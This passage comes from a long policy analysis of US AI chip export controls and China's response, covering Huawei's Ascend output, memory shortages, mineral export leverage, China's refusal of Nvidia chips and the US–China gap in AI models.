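The last column is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's TPP relative to an H100. More than 40% of the total depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use up its stockpile this year. CXMT therefore has to produce much more HBM in 2027 just to replace what Huawei loses.

The total may be too high. Huawei's Eric Xu said in October that mass production of the 950DT would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to 世界新聞網's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年*. Without any 950DTs, the total would be about 720,000 H100s.

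Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At prices from the start of the year, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in about $12.5 billion. The comparison is inexact because Huawei uses some of its chips in its own data centres, but it suggests that Epoch AI's figures for those two chips are reasonable.

Other Chinese companies are growing too. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million advanced AI chips this year, 136% more than in 2025, with Huawei holding more than half the market. According to CSIS, Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which it claims are comparable to Nvidia's H20. At least nine Chinese companies have shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 chips each. Cambricon has raised the price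 of its next chip by 20% to 30%, so it seems to be short of memory as well.

### Half of one market, a few per cent of the computing

Estimates of China's success range from about 1% to 50%, depending mainly on what the estimate compares.

| Estimate for 2026 | Chinese output | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei | 6.89 million from US companies | 0.9% to 2.3% |
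| McGuire, median case | 1 million Huawei chips | Nvidia's output of computing power | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million Huawei chips | Nvidia's output of computing power | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei | 23 million from Nvidia | Under 4% |
| TrendForce | All Chinese-made AI chips | The AI chip market in China | 50% |

The Institute for Progress figures come from *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), a statement to a US Senate committee. McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. CSIS reports the TrendForce projection.

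The B300, Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell chip, has a TPP of 54,000 based on its peak 4-bit speed, about 3.4 times an H100's. By that measure, Epoch AI's total for Huawei would equal about 260,000 B300s, well above the institute's range. Without the 910Cs, the total would be about 160,000, the top of that range. The two groups may therefore disagree mostly about how much foreign memory Huawei had left. All four estimates of computing power still put Huawei's output at a low single-digit percentage of American output.

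TrendForce's 50% figure is compatible with this because China buys a small share of the world's AI chips. If Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents were half of everything sold in China, the whole Chinese market would equal less than 8% of Nvidia's output. If China's imports then fell by half, Huawei's share would rise to two thirds even if it made no more chips.

Market shares based on chip counts can also hide differences in quality. An H200 has twice the processing power and three times the memory speed of a 950PR, but each counts as one chip. Figures for legal sales also leave out smuggled chips and the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

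Xu said that Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad because it could not make nearly enough Ascend chips for China. He expected the worldwide shortage of AI chips to last until 2029, and longer in China.

### Using more chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks into one system. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 GPUs. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 CloudMatrix 384 systems, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026).

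DeepSeek reportedly wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). Their combined rated processing power is about that of 24,000 B300s. The Ascends would cost about $6 billion at Huawei's September price, while the B300s would cost less than $1 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each.

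Huawei compares better when memory speed matters most. In that case, DeepSeek's chips could replace about 80,000 B300s, worth $3.2 billion, and Huawei would cost nearly twice as much rather than six times as much.

Using more chips also means more breakdowns. If a chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 160,000 has a failure about every 16 minutes, compared with nearly two hours for a cluster of 24,000. Engineers have to save their work more often and keep more spares.

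Chips in large clusters also waste time waiting for data from each other. According to 李, Huawei says that its new connections let a 100,000-chip cluster use 35% of its peak processing power, up from 20%. If customers see the same improvement, it would be worth as much as adding 75,000 chips to a cluster of that size with the old connections. Huawei has an interest in publishing a good number, and results will vary with the model.

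Some of the loss comes from software. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, although its rated TPP is 80% of the H100's. Companies can recover part of the lost performance by rewriting their code for Huawei's chips. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the release of its V4 model in April 2026, and DeepSeek adapted the model to Huawei's software. Rewriting code takes skilled people away from other work, though much of it only has to be done once for each kind of chip.

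Electricity is a much smaller problem for China than making enough chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for a real H100 in a standard server. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $420 a year per H100-equivalent, while the data centre cost $79,000 per H100-equivalent, or $6.4 billion in total. China also has plenty of electricity.

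### The next chips

Huawei's Ascend 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). It will have a TPP of about 16,000, slightly more than the H200. McGuire had not expected Huawei to reach this level until late 2027. But the chip may not be available in large numbers when it is ready, and Huawei has barely begun to make the 950DT.

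Huawei wants to double performance again with the 970 in 2028. SMIC's next process will probably fit only about 20% more transistors per square millimetre, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both make packaging failures more likely or more expensive.

Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. This could make its chips denser without EUV machines, but the first Ascend chip to use the method isn't due until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack processors in 2028, using a much more advanced TSMC process.

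Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a constraint. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei, and Epoch AI thinks this will fall to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in processing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two shows that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's total processing power would be roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The improvement in memory supply would therefore raise Huawei's output only from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to about 1%.

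### Learning by making more

Manufacturers usually get better with practice. On a learning curve, the cost of making a product falls by a fixed share each time the total number ever made doubles. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described this pattern for aeroplanes in 1936. If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, then after total output has grown to n times its starting level, the cost is

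starting cost × n^(−0.32)

Suppose a Chinese company has made 1 million memory stacks and can make the next one for $1,000, while foreign companies sell similar stacks for $500. If customers are free to choose, they buy the foreign ones, and the Chinese company gains no more production experience. The table shows how its costs change if the government or a lack of alternatives guarantees it some sales.

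| Time | No guaranteed sales | 1 million stacks a year | 3 million stacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $1,000 | $800 | $640 |
| After 3 years | $1,000 | $640 | $476 |
| After 7 years | $1,000 | $512 | $370 |

The company has to sell about 7.6 million more stacks before its cost per stack falls to $500. If it sells them at cost, its customers pay about $1.1 billion more in total than they would for foreign stacks. Larger orders shorten the wait from over seven years to about two and a half, but they don't change that total.

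This kind of demand helps explain CXMT's decision to start making HBM3E. Few companies would begin production with a yield of 20% to 30% if customers could buy better memory elsewhere at a normal price. DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 chips would likewise give Huawei a large order for the 950DT before the company has made many of them.

The learning rate for Chinese HBM is unknown, and experience cannot make up for equipment that CXMT isn't allowed to buy. Each new generation of HBM also partly restarts the learning curve. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are already selling HBM4, so CXMT could reach a good yield on HBM3E just as its customers need something better.

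Guaranteed sales can also make a company complacent. China has at least nine AI chip designers competing for customers, which should keep pressure on Huawei. But those designers have few alternatives to SMIC for advanced processors or to CXMT for HBM, so they will probably have to keep buying from both suppliers even if the suppliers improve slowly.

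## How the country cut off can answer

China will need years to make chips and memory that can replace what it cannot buy. In the meantime, it can make the controls more expensive for the United States. It has restricted exports of minerals that American factories need, kept out chips that Washington had approved for sale, and opened a legal case against Nvidia.

### Minerals as a chokepoint

China supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). Refiners extract this metal as a by-product of making aluminium, and manufacturers use it in power electronics and radio chips. They use germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China also does over 90% of the world's rare-earth refining. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in cars, missiles and factory machines.

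AI processors contain very little of these materials, so a cut-off mostly hurts carmakers and defence companies. That may suit China, because those companies have no stake in chip controls and would have good reason to complain about them.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Has restricted AI chips since October 2022 | Requires export licences for gallium and germanium |
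| December 2024 | Restricts memory and more chipmaking machines | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and restricts the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends the Entity List to affiliates | Extends rare-earth licensing to some foreign-made goods |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Suspends the October rules and the 2024 ban for about a year |
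| November 2026 | Extends the suspension by two months and restricts rented computing | Extends its suspensions by two months |

The licences of April 2025 had an effect within weeks. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it could not get enough magnets. Washington responded by restricting sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. It also let Nvidia sell the H20 again that month, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was part of the deal on magnets. But Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the change, so the minerals may not have been the only reason for it.

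The October 2025 rules went much further, covering foreign goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). A $200 million lithography machine would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained $200,000 of these materials. The rules resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which also controls goods made abroad because of an input used to make them. President Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, three weeks after China announced the rules.

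China kept its licensing system. It promised general licences for American users, according to The National Law Review (2025), but exporters still need permission. US officials complain that magnets have arrived more slowly than they expected. A licensing office can slow shipments to apply pressure without openly breaking the truce.

### The suspended affiliates rule

The main American concession on export controls concerned a rule that BIS had published on 30 September 2025. The rule extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed companies, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Without such a rule, a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with another name until BIS lists the subsidiary too.

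The rule adds together the stakes of listed companies, so it covers a firm owned 30% by one and 20% by another, as The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains. The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of one firm, and that firm owns half of another, the rule covers both, although the listed company's indirect stake in the second is only 25%. A 49% stake alone does not trigger the rule, even if it comes with control of the board.

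Nexperia, a Dutch maker of inexpensive chips for cars, shows how widely such a rule could reach. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of the company in the same week, fearing that Wingtech would move Nexperia's technology and production to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips within weeks.

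The rule would add little for the best AI chips, because the headquarters test already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It would matter more for spare parts, older machines and software. BIS estimated that the suspension would save exporters only 245 licence applications in a year, but many sellers would drop a doubtful customer without applying.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, with the rule returning automatically the next day. On 5 November BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no substantive reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), but the trade truce expires on the same date. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended the pause on its October 2025 rules to that date too.

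A week later, the United States published its rule on rented computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding that Washington would add no new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. Washington says the rule closes loopholes. China's commerce ministry said the rule went against the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

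China could have retaliated by doing nothing, because the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to lapse on 27 November. Instead it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A separate ban on exports to US military users stayed in force. Beijing may have wanted to protect the tariff deal, or to keep the threat available for Trump and Xi's next meeting, which was expected in December, but there is little evidence to show which.

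The minerals have given China considerable leverage. They helped get the H20 and design software back on sale and have kept the affiliates rule on hold for over a year, but they did not stop Washington from restricting a major source of China's computing power.

### Turning away the chips

China has also refused chips that the United States was willing to sell. In July 2025, just after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Officials discouraged companies from buying it, and production stopped in late August, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* (2026).

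That autumn, the authorities told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Trivium's *Doing Their Own Work Well* points out that most Chinese data centres receive some state money, and that Beijing can easily relax the order because it never published the order as a regulation. Local governments also cut the electricity bills of some large data centres by up to half, because Chinese chips use more power.

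China's policy on the H200 was less steady. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that Chinese officials held emergency meetings about the chip in December 2025 and considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each order. In January, Beijing reportedly approved more than 400,000 of the two million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered, according to figures relayed in Geo News' *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (2026). But the buyers pulled back after new government guidance. In May, China also blocked a gaming card that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*.

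By August, small batches of H200s were reaching ByteDance and Tencent. Regulators also let companies use the chips in Hong Kong, where space and power are limited, according to a Financial Times report cited in Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*.

The same report may explain the 600,000 H200s later said to be waiting in Hong Kong. In August Nvidia had about 500,000 in stock, mainly for Chinese customers. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that very few had reached even Hong Kong by mid-July. If the Hong Kong figure is right, most of those chips probably arrived after July, and many may have been unsold Nvidia stock, which would explain why they don't appear in its revenue.

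#### Why refuse what your companies want?

One reason for the government to keep Nvidia out is that a company choosing a chip has little reason to consider the benefit its order brings to others. Suppose ten companies need AI chips, and Chinese chips cost each of them 100 million yuan more than Nvidia's. Each order for Chinese chips gives the chipmaker experience that later saves each of the ten companies 15 million yuan. If only one company buys Chinese chips, it pays an extra 100 million and saves 15 million. If all ten do, each pays an extra 100 million and saves 150 million. Each company is better off buying from Nvidia whatever the others do, but all ten are better off if the government keeps Nvidia out. Nobody knows the true saving, and if each order saved each company only 8 million yuan, the same policy would leave all ten worse off.

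China also has reason to doubt that the supply would last, since Washington banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months. A company that builds its software around Nvidia chips will find it harder to switch after the next ban.

Chinese officials reportedly worry that H200s could contain hidden vulnerabilities because the chips pass through the United States on their way to China, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026). Nvidia says its chips have no back doors, but members of Congress have proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, so the suspicion has some basis.

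Finally, refusing the chips may be a bargaining tactic. The United States gains little in negotiations by permitting H200 sales if China doesn't buy them, and holding out might one day get China an offer of Blackwells.

Which of these mattered most is largely guesswork. The orders were mostly unpublished, the accounts come from unnamed people, and the ministries did not answer Reuters' questions. Protecting Chinese chipmakers fits what China let in better than fear of hidden functions does. If officials had mainly feared hidden functions, they probably would not have let Tencent and ByteDance use H200s at all. According to CNA, officials allowed H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and wanted companies to run finished models on domestic processors. The orders for 3 million less powerful Nvidia graphics cards are harder to reconcile with protecting chipmakers, unless Beijing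 plans to hold those back too.

In the short run, China's refusal of American chips furthers the aim of US export controls, because China takes far fewer chips than the United States has approved. Chinese companies bear the cost, and the asking price of an H200 server on the mainland roughly tripled in a year. The controls weaken later if the protected market gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers enough experience to make American chips unnecessary. Washington would then have less leverage over China, and Nvidia would have permanently lost a large market.

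### A supplier caught between two laws

In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, for about $7 billion. China's market regulator had to approve the deal because both companies sold in China, and it did so on several conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying its GPUs and Mellanox's equipment to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and could not force customers to buy them together.

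Two years later, US law barred Nvidia from selling China its best GPUs, so the company could no longer fully satisfy both governments. The Chinese regulator opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024, a week after the United States restricted exports of memory and more chipmaking machines. In September 2025, during trade talks in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the antitrust law and the conditions of the Mellanox approval.

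The regulator's statement did not say which condition Nvidia had broken. It was probably one about supply, because Nvidia had earlier told investors that Chinese regulators were examining whether its compliance with US export controls discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers. It may instead have been about bundling, and American officials have since asked Nvidia similar questions about its networking gear. The timing of both announcements suggests that the case was also meant as leverage, though the legal complaint could still be valid. Nvidia says it complies with the law.

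China can fine a company up to 10% of its previous year's sales for antitrust violations. In 2015 it fined Qualcomm $975 million, or 8% of the company's Chinese sales. Nvidia's sales in China were about $17 billion in the year before the preliminary finding. A similar penalty would therefore be around $1.4 billion, which is less than Nvidia now earns in gross profit every two days.

A fine of that size would not make Nvidia break US export law, but legal pressure gives American companies another reason to lobby for looser controls. A company has more to lose if it is planning a merger that needs China's approval. Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, in 2018 after China did not approve it in time.

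China can also drop a case in exchange for concessions. The White House said in November 2025 that China had agreed, as part of the truce, to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain. China would also now struggle to blame Nvidia for not supplying H200s, because China itself kept out the ones Washington had approved.

### Who can wait longer

When each country can cut the other off, the size of the eventual damage matters less than when it starts and how soon a replacement ends it. In a simplified example, the United States loses access to Chinese minerals and has six months of stock. It then loses $5 billion a month until new refineries open, three years after the cut-off. China loses access to foreign AI chips. Its existing chips keep working, so its losses start near zero, but the monthly loss grows by $0.2 billion each month for five years, until domestic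 chips are good enough.

| Time since both cut-offs | American loss so far | Chinese loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | $4 billion |
| 1 year | $30 billion | $14 billion |
| 2 years | $90 billion | $58 billion |
| 3 years | $150 billion | $130 billion |
| 5 years | $150 billion | $360 billion |

In this hypothetical example, China eventually loses more than twice as much as the United States, but for most of the first three years the United States has lost more. A president who faces voters within two years may therefore settle first. With a twelve-month stockpile of minerals instead of a six-month one, the United States would have lost $60 billion after two years, about the same as China.

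The time it takes to replace lost supplies also favours the United States in the long run, though by less than President Trump suggests. He said in November 2026 that the country would have all the rare earths it needs in ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. Past projects took much longer. MP Materials restarted a Californian mine in 2018 but didn't begin producing refined rare earths there until 2023. Japan began paying for other sources after China restricted shipments to it in 2010, but still bought more than half of its rare earths from China over a decade later.

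| Input | Evidence on replacement time |
|---|---|
| Gallium | In late 2025, no Western project was likely to reach scale within a year |
| Common rare earths, refined | About five years from reopening a mine to refined output, in MP Materials' case |
| Heavy rare earths, used in heat-resistant magnets | Lynas, an Australian company, first produced one in Malaysia in 2025, about 12 years after it began refining there |
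| AI chips about as powerful as the H200 | Huawei expects one in early 2027, more than four years after the first US controls, with volume uncertain |
| Chips made with Chinese EUV machines | First working chips perhaps in 2030, with commercial production later |

Refining is difficult and dirty, but Western engineers know how to do it. The main problem is price, because Chinese producers can sell cheaply enough to ruin a newcomer. The US government has dealt with this by guaranteeing MP Materials a minimum price. China has no such simple remedy for its lack of EUV machines, because its engineers still have to work out how to build them. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China's priority is to end its dependence on the United States within two to three years. For the most advanced chips, that timeline looks about as optimistic as Trump's ten months.

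China's hold over minerals is therefore likely to weaken sooner than America's hold over advanced chips. That gives Beijing a reason to use its minerals leverage soon, but every cut-off leads more governments to pay for refineries. A threat that both sides keep suspending for a few months at a time still encourages some substitutes, but less than an actual ban would.

The example is wrong about China in one important way because it leaves out rented chips, which a data centre abroad can turn off overnight. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from*, Tencent's president said within days of the November rule, "It sets everyone back in China", and bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant to serve ByteDance. China's last mineral suspension expires three weeks before the deadline for licensing existing rentals.

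## What denial has achieved, and whether to sell, deny or hold the leverage

The United States denies China chips mainly to hold back Chinese AI. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Whether the controls have succeeded depends on how far behind Chinese models would have been without them, which nobody can measure directly.

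### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates for 2026 put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. The UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, found it about eight months behind and concluded that the gap was growing. But an independent index shows a fairly steady gap, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap could reach nine months.

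Stanford University's AI Index describes the AI gap between the US and China as "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The 2.7% is a difference in score, and even a small difference can take months to make up.

Kimi K3's standing against American models depends heavily on the test. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, released the model in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks that it had chosen itself. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. But when the British and American institutes tested how well models exploit flaws in a web browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The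 Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models got full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

Comparing release dates also understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this.

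These figures mostly measure how many months ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The time China needs to match today's best American model can be different. Ahmed reports that in late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. If American models had passed 47 seven months earlier, they would have gained about 2.6 points a month since. A Chinese developer gaining two points a month would need nine months to reach 65.

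### How much of the gap comes from chips

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot trains its models on rented computing, much of it abroad. If it loses all of that foreign capacity, it expects to need at least 12 months between major releases instead of six, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One of them said capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. This forecast concerns a rule that is only weeks old, and Moonshot is already looking for chips to rent in Europe.

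Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese AI developers lack computing power because of both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025. Even without controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought far fewer chips than American ones.

The top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that this should put China about 13 months behind, as ChinaTalk reports. The institute thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves roughly the gap that testers observe.

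Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation. Saif Khan, a researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. But Khan has worked with the Institute for Progress, so the two estimates are not independent.

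Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The defences arrived within months of the rule on rented computing, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has already missed a release date, and a person familiar with its plans partly blamed the defences against distillation.

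There is no good baseline from before the controls either. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first chip controls, so it cannot show whether the gap grew when the controls began.

### Why cheaper training shortens a lead

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. Developers also keep adding chips. Suppose the two trends together multiply everyone's effective computing by g each year, and the leader has R times as much as the follower. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

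12 × log(R) / log(g) months

| Yearly growth in effective computing (g) | Leader has 4 times as much | 16 times | 64 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 10 months | 21 months | 31 months |
| 13-fold | 6.5 months | 13 months | 19.5 months |
| 50-fold | 4 months | 8.5 months | 13 months |

The middle row reproduces the institute's figure of 13 months. At that rate, each doubling of the American advantage adds only about three months to the lead. Faster progress shortens every lead in the table, even if no extra chips reach China.

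The same progress also helps the leader. At 13-fold growth a year, a developer with 100 units of effective computing has 1,600 after 13 months, but a rival that started with 1,600 then has 25,600, still 16 times as much. Denial therefore does little to keep China from reaching any fixed level of ability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, for more than a year or two. It does more where the relative amount of computing matters, for example in how many copies of a model a country can run.

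Some analysts think the chip shortage has made Chinese developers more efficient. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists this alongside distillation as an explanation for the narrowing gap. Chinese developers have certainly found some important ways to save computing. But Epoch AI's Anson Ho, cited by ChinaTalk, sees little reason to expect developers with less computing to find such savings faster, because finding them takes experiments, which themselves need computing. American developers can also copy what Chinese developers publish.

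Heim argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A country with few chips can concentrate them on one excellent model, but then has fewer left for serving customers and trying new ideas. A strong Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed.

### What American suppliers have lost

Export controls cost American companies sales, which could reduce the research that keeps them ahead. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tracks American suppliers after their Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. They lost a combined $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The economists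 found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

The study is better evidence than a company's own complaints because it compares affected suppliers with others. But a fall in market value reflects what investors expected, and lower profits do not always mean less research. Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the fiscal year when the 2022 controls began to $12.9 billion two years later. It might have risen more without the controls, though Nvidia had plenty of money to spend because of the AI boom.

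Nvidia's sales in China were about $17 billion a year before the H20 restrictions took full effect. At its current margin, those sales would bring in nearly $13 billion of gross profit, an amount Nvidia now earns worldwide in about two weeks. While chips are scarce, it can sell most of what China doesn't take to other buyers. Toolmakers have more to lose, because Applied Materials and Lam Research get 30% or more of their sales from China. If they lost all of those sales and kept research at a fixed share of revenue, their research budgets would shrink by about a third.

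### The case for selling

Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants to sell China more chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. They argue that sales pay for American research, keep Chinese software tied to Nvidia's and deprive Huawei of customers.

The point about software is a good one, because a developer that rewrites its code for Huawei's chips, as DeepSeek did for V4, makes it easier for the next one to follow. But selling can prevent this only if China's government lets companies buy, and it kept most of the permitted H200s out. After four years of denial, Chinese companies evidently still depend heavily on American hardware. About two thirds of China's AI computing will come from American chips by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on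 American chips*, which favours tighter controls.

The research argument is weak while Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes. It would be stronger in a glut, when orders from China would add to Nvidia's total sales.

Selling would also shorten the American lead, a drawback its supporters tend to play down. Sacks has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". According to the 13-fold row of the table, sales that doubled China's computing would cut that lead by about three months.

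### Would China have built substitutes anyway?

Selling makes the most sense if denial is driving China to make its own chips. Supporters of denial reply that China decided to do so long before denial began, and both sides can cite real events.

| Event | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| In 2014 China set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 it aimed to make 40% of its chips by 2020 | The government wanted substitutes before the AI chip controls | How fast they would have arrived |
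| In 2020 plants in China made about 16% of the chips sold there, and Chinese-owned companies only about 6% | Money and ambition achieved little while foreign chips were easy to buy | Whether the early investments simply needed more time |
| In 2019 Washington restricted Huawei, and China set up a second fund of about 204 billion yuan | Huawei suddenly had to find Chinese suppliers | The fund's effect, since the press had reported plans for it in 2018 |
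| After 2022 Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10–15% to 35%, and a third fund raised 344 billion yuan | Substitution sped up after the controls | How much came from subsidies, the AI boom or fear of later bans |
| In 2025 and 2026 Beijing kept out chips that Washington had approved | China wants its own chips even when it can buy foreign ones | Whether it would have refused if Washington had never cut it off |

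Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed if China could have bought chips freely after 2022. Comparing Chinese toolmakers' progress across products helps a little. They have gained most in equipment for older chips, much of which the United States never restricted, and least in lithography, where the restrictions are tightest. However, how hard each tool is to make probably explains more of that pattern than the restrictions do.

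Denying China AI chips also encourages substitution by giving Huawei customers, but denying it chipmaking machines limits what Huawei can make for them. The evidence suggests that denial changed companies' behaviour more than the government's. Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry, but Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to try Huawei's chips while they could buy Nvidia's. So far, the extra demand has raised output far more than it has narrowed the technical gap.

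Even knowing when China would make enough good chips under each policy would not settle the dispute. Suppose it would do so by 2036 if it could buy foreign ones freely, and by 2033 if it could not. Denial would then keep China short of chips for seven years, but Washington would lose its leverage three years sooner. That trade makes sense for someone who expects the most important advances in AI before 2033, but not for someone who expects a long commercial rivalry.

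### The case for denial

Chris McGuire and David Feith, both former US officials, favour strict controls. Supporters of this position can argue that foreign chips add more to China's AI now than somewhat slower progress at Huawei would take away later. They can make this argument even if the controls have led China to replace foreign chips faster.

The quantities support them. The 879,000 chips that the United States had approved for China by May 2026 have at least as much processing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Weaker chips can matter too, because memory speed counts for more than processing power when running a finished model. Nvidia intended at least 1.3 million H20s for China in 2025, according to City Journal's *Trump’s Misguided Chips Deal With China*. They would have equalled only about 195,000 H100s in processing power but more than 1.5 million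 in memory speed.

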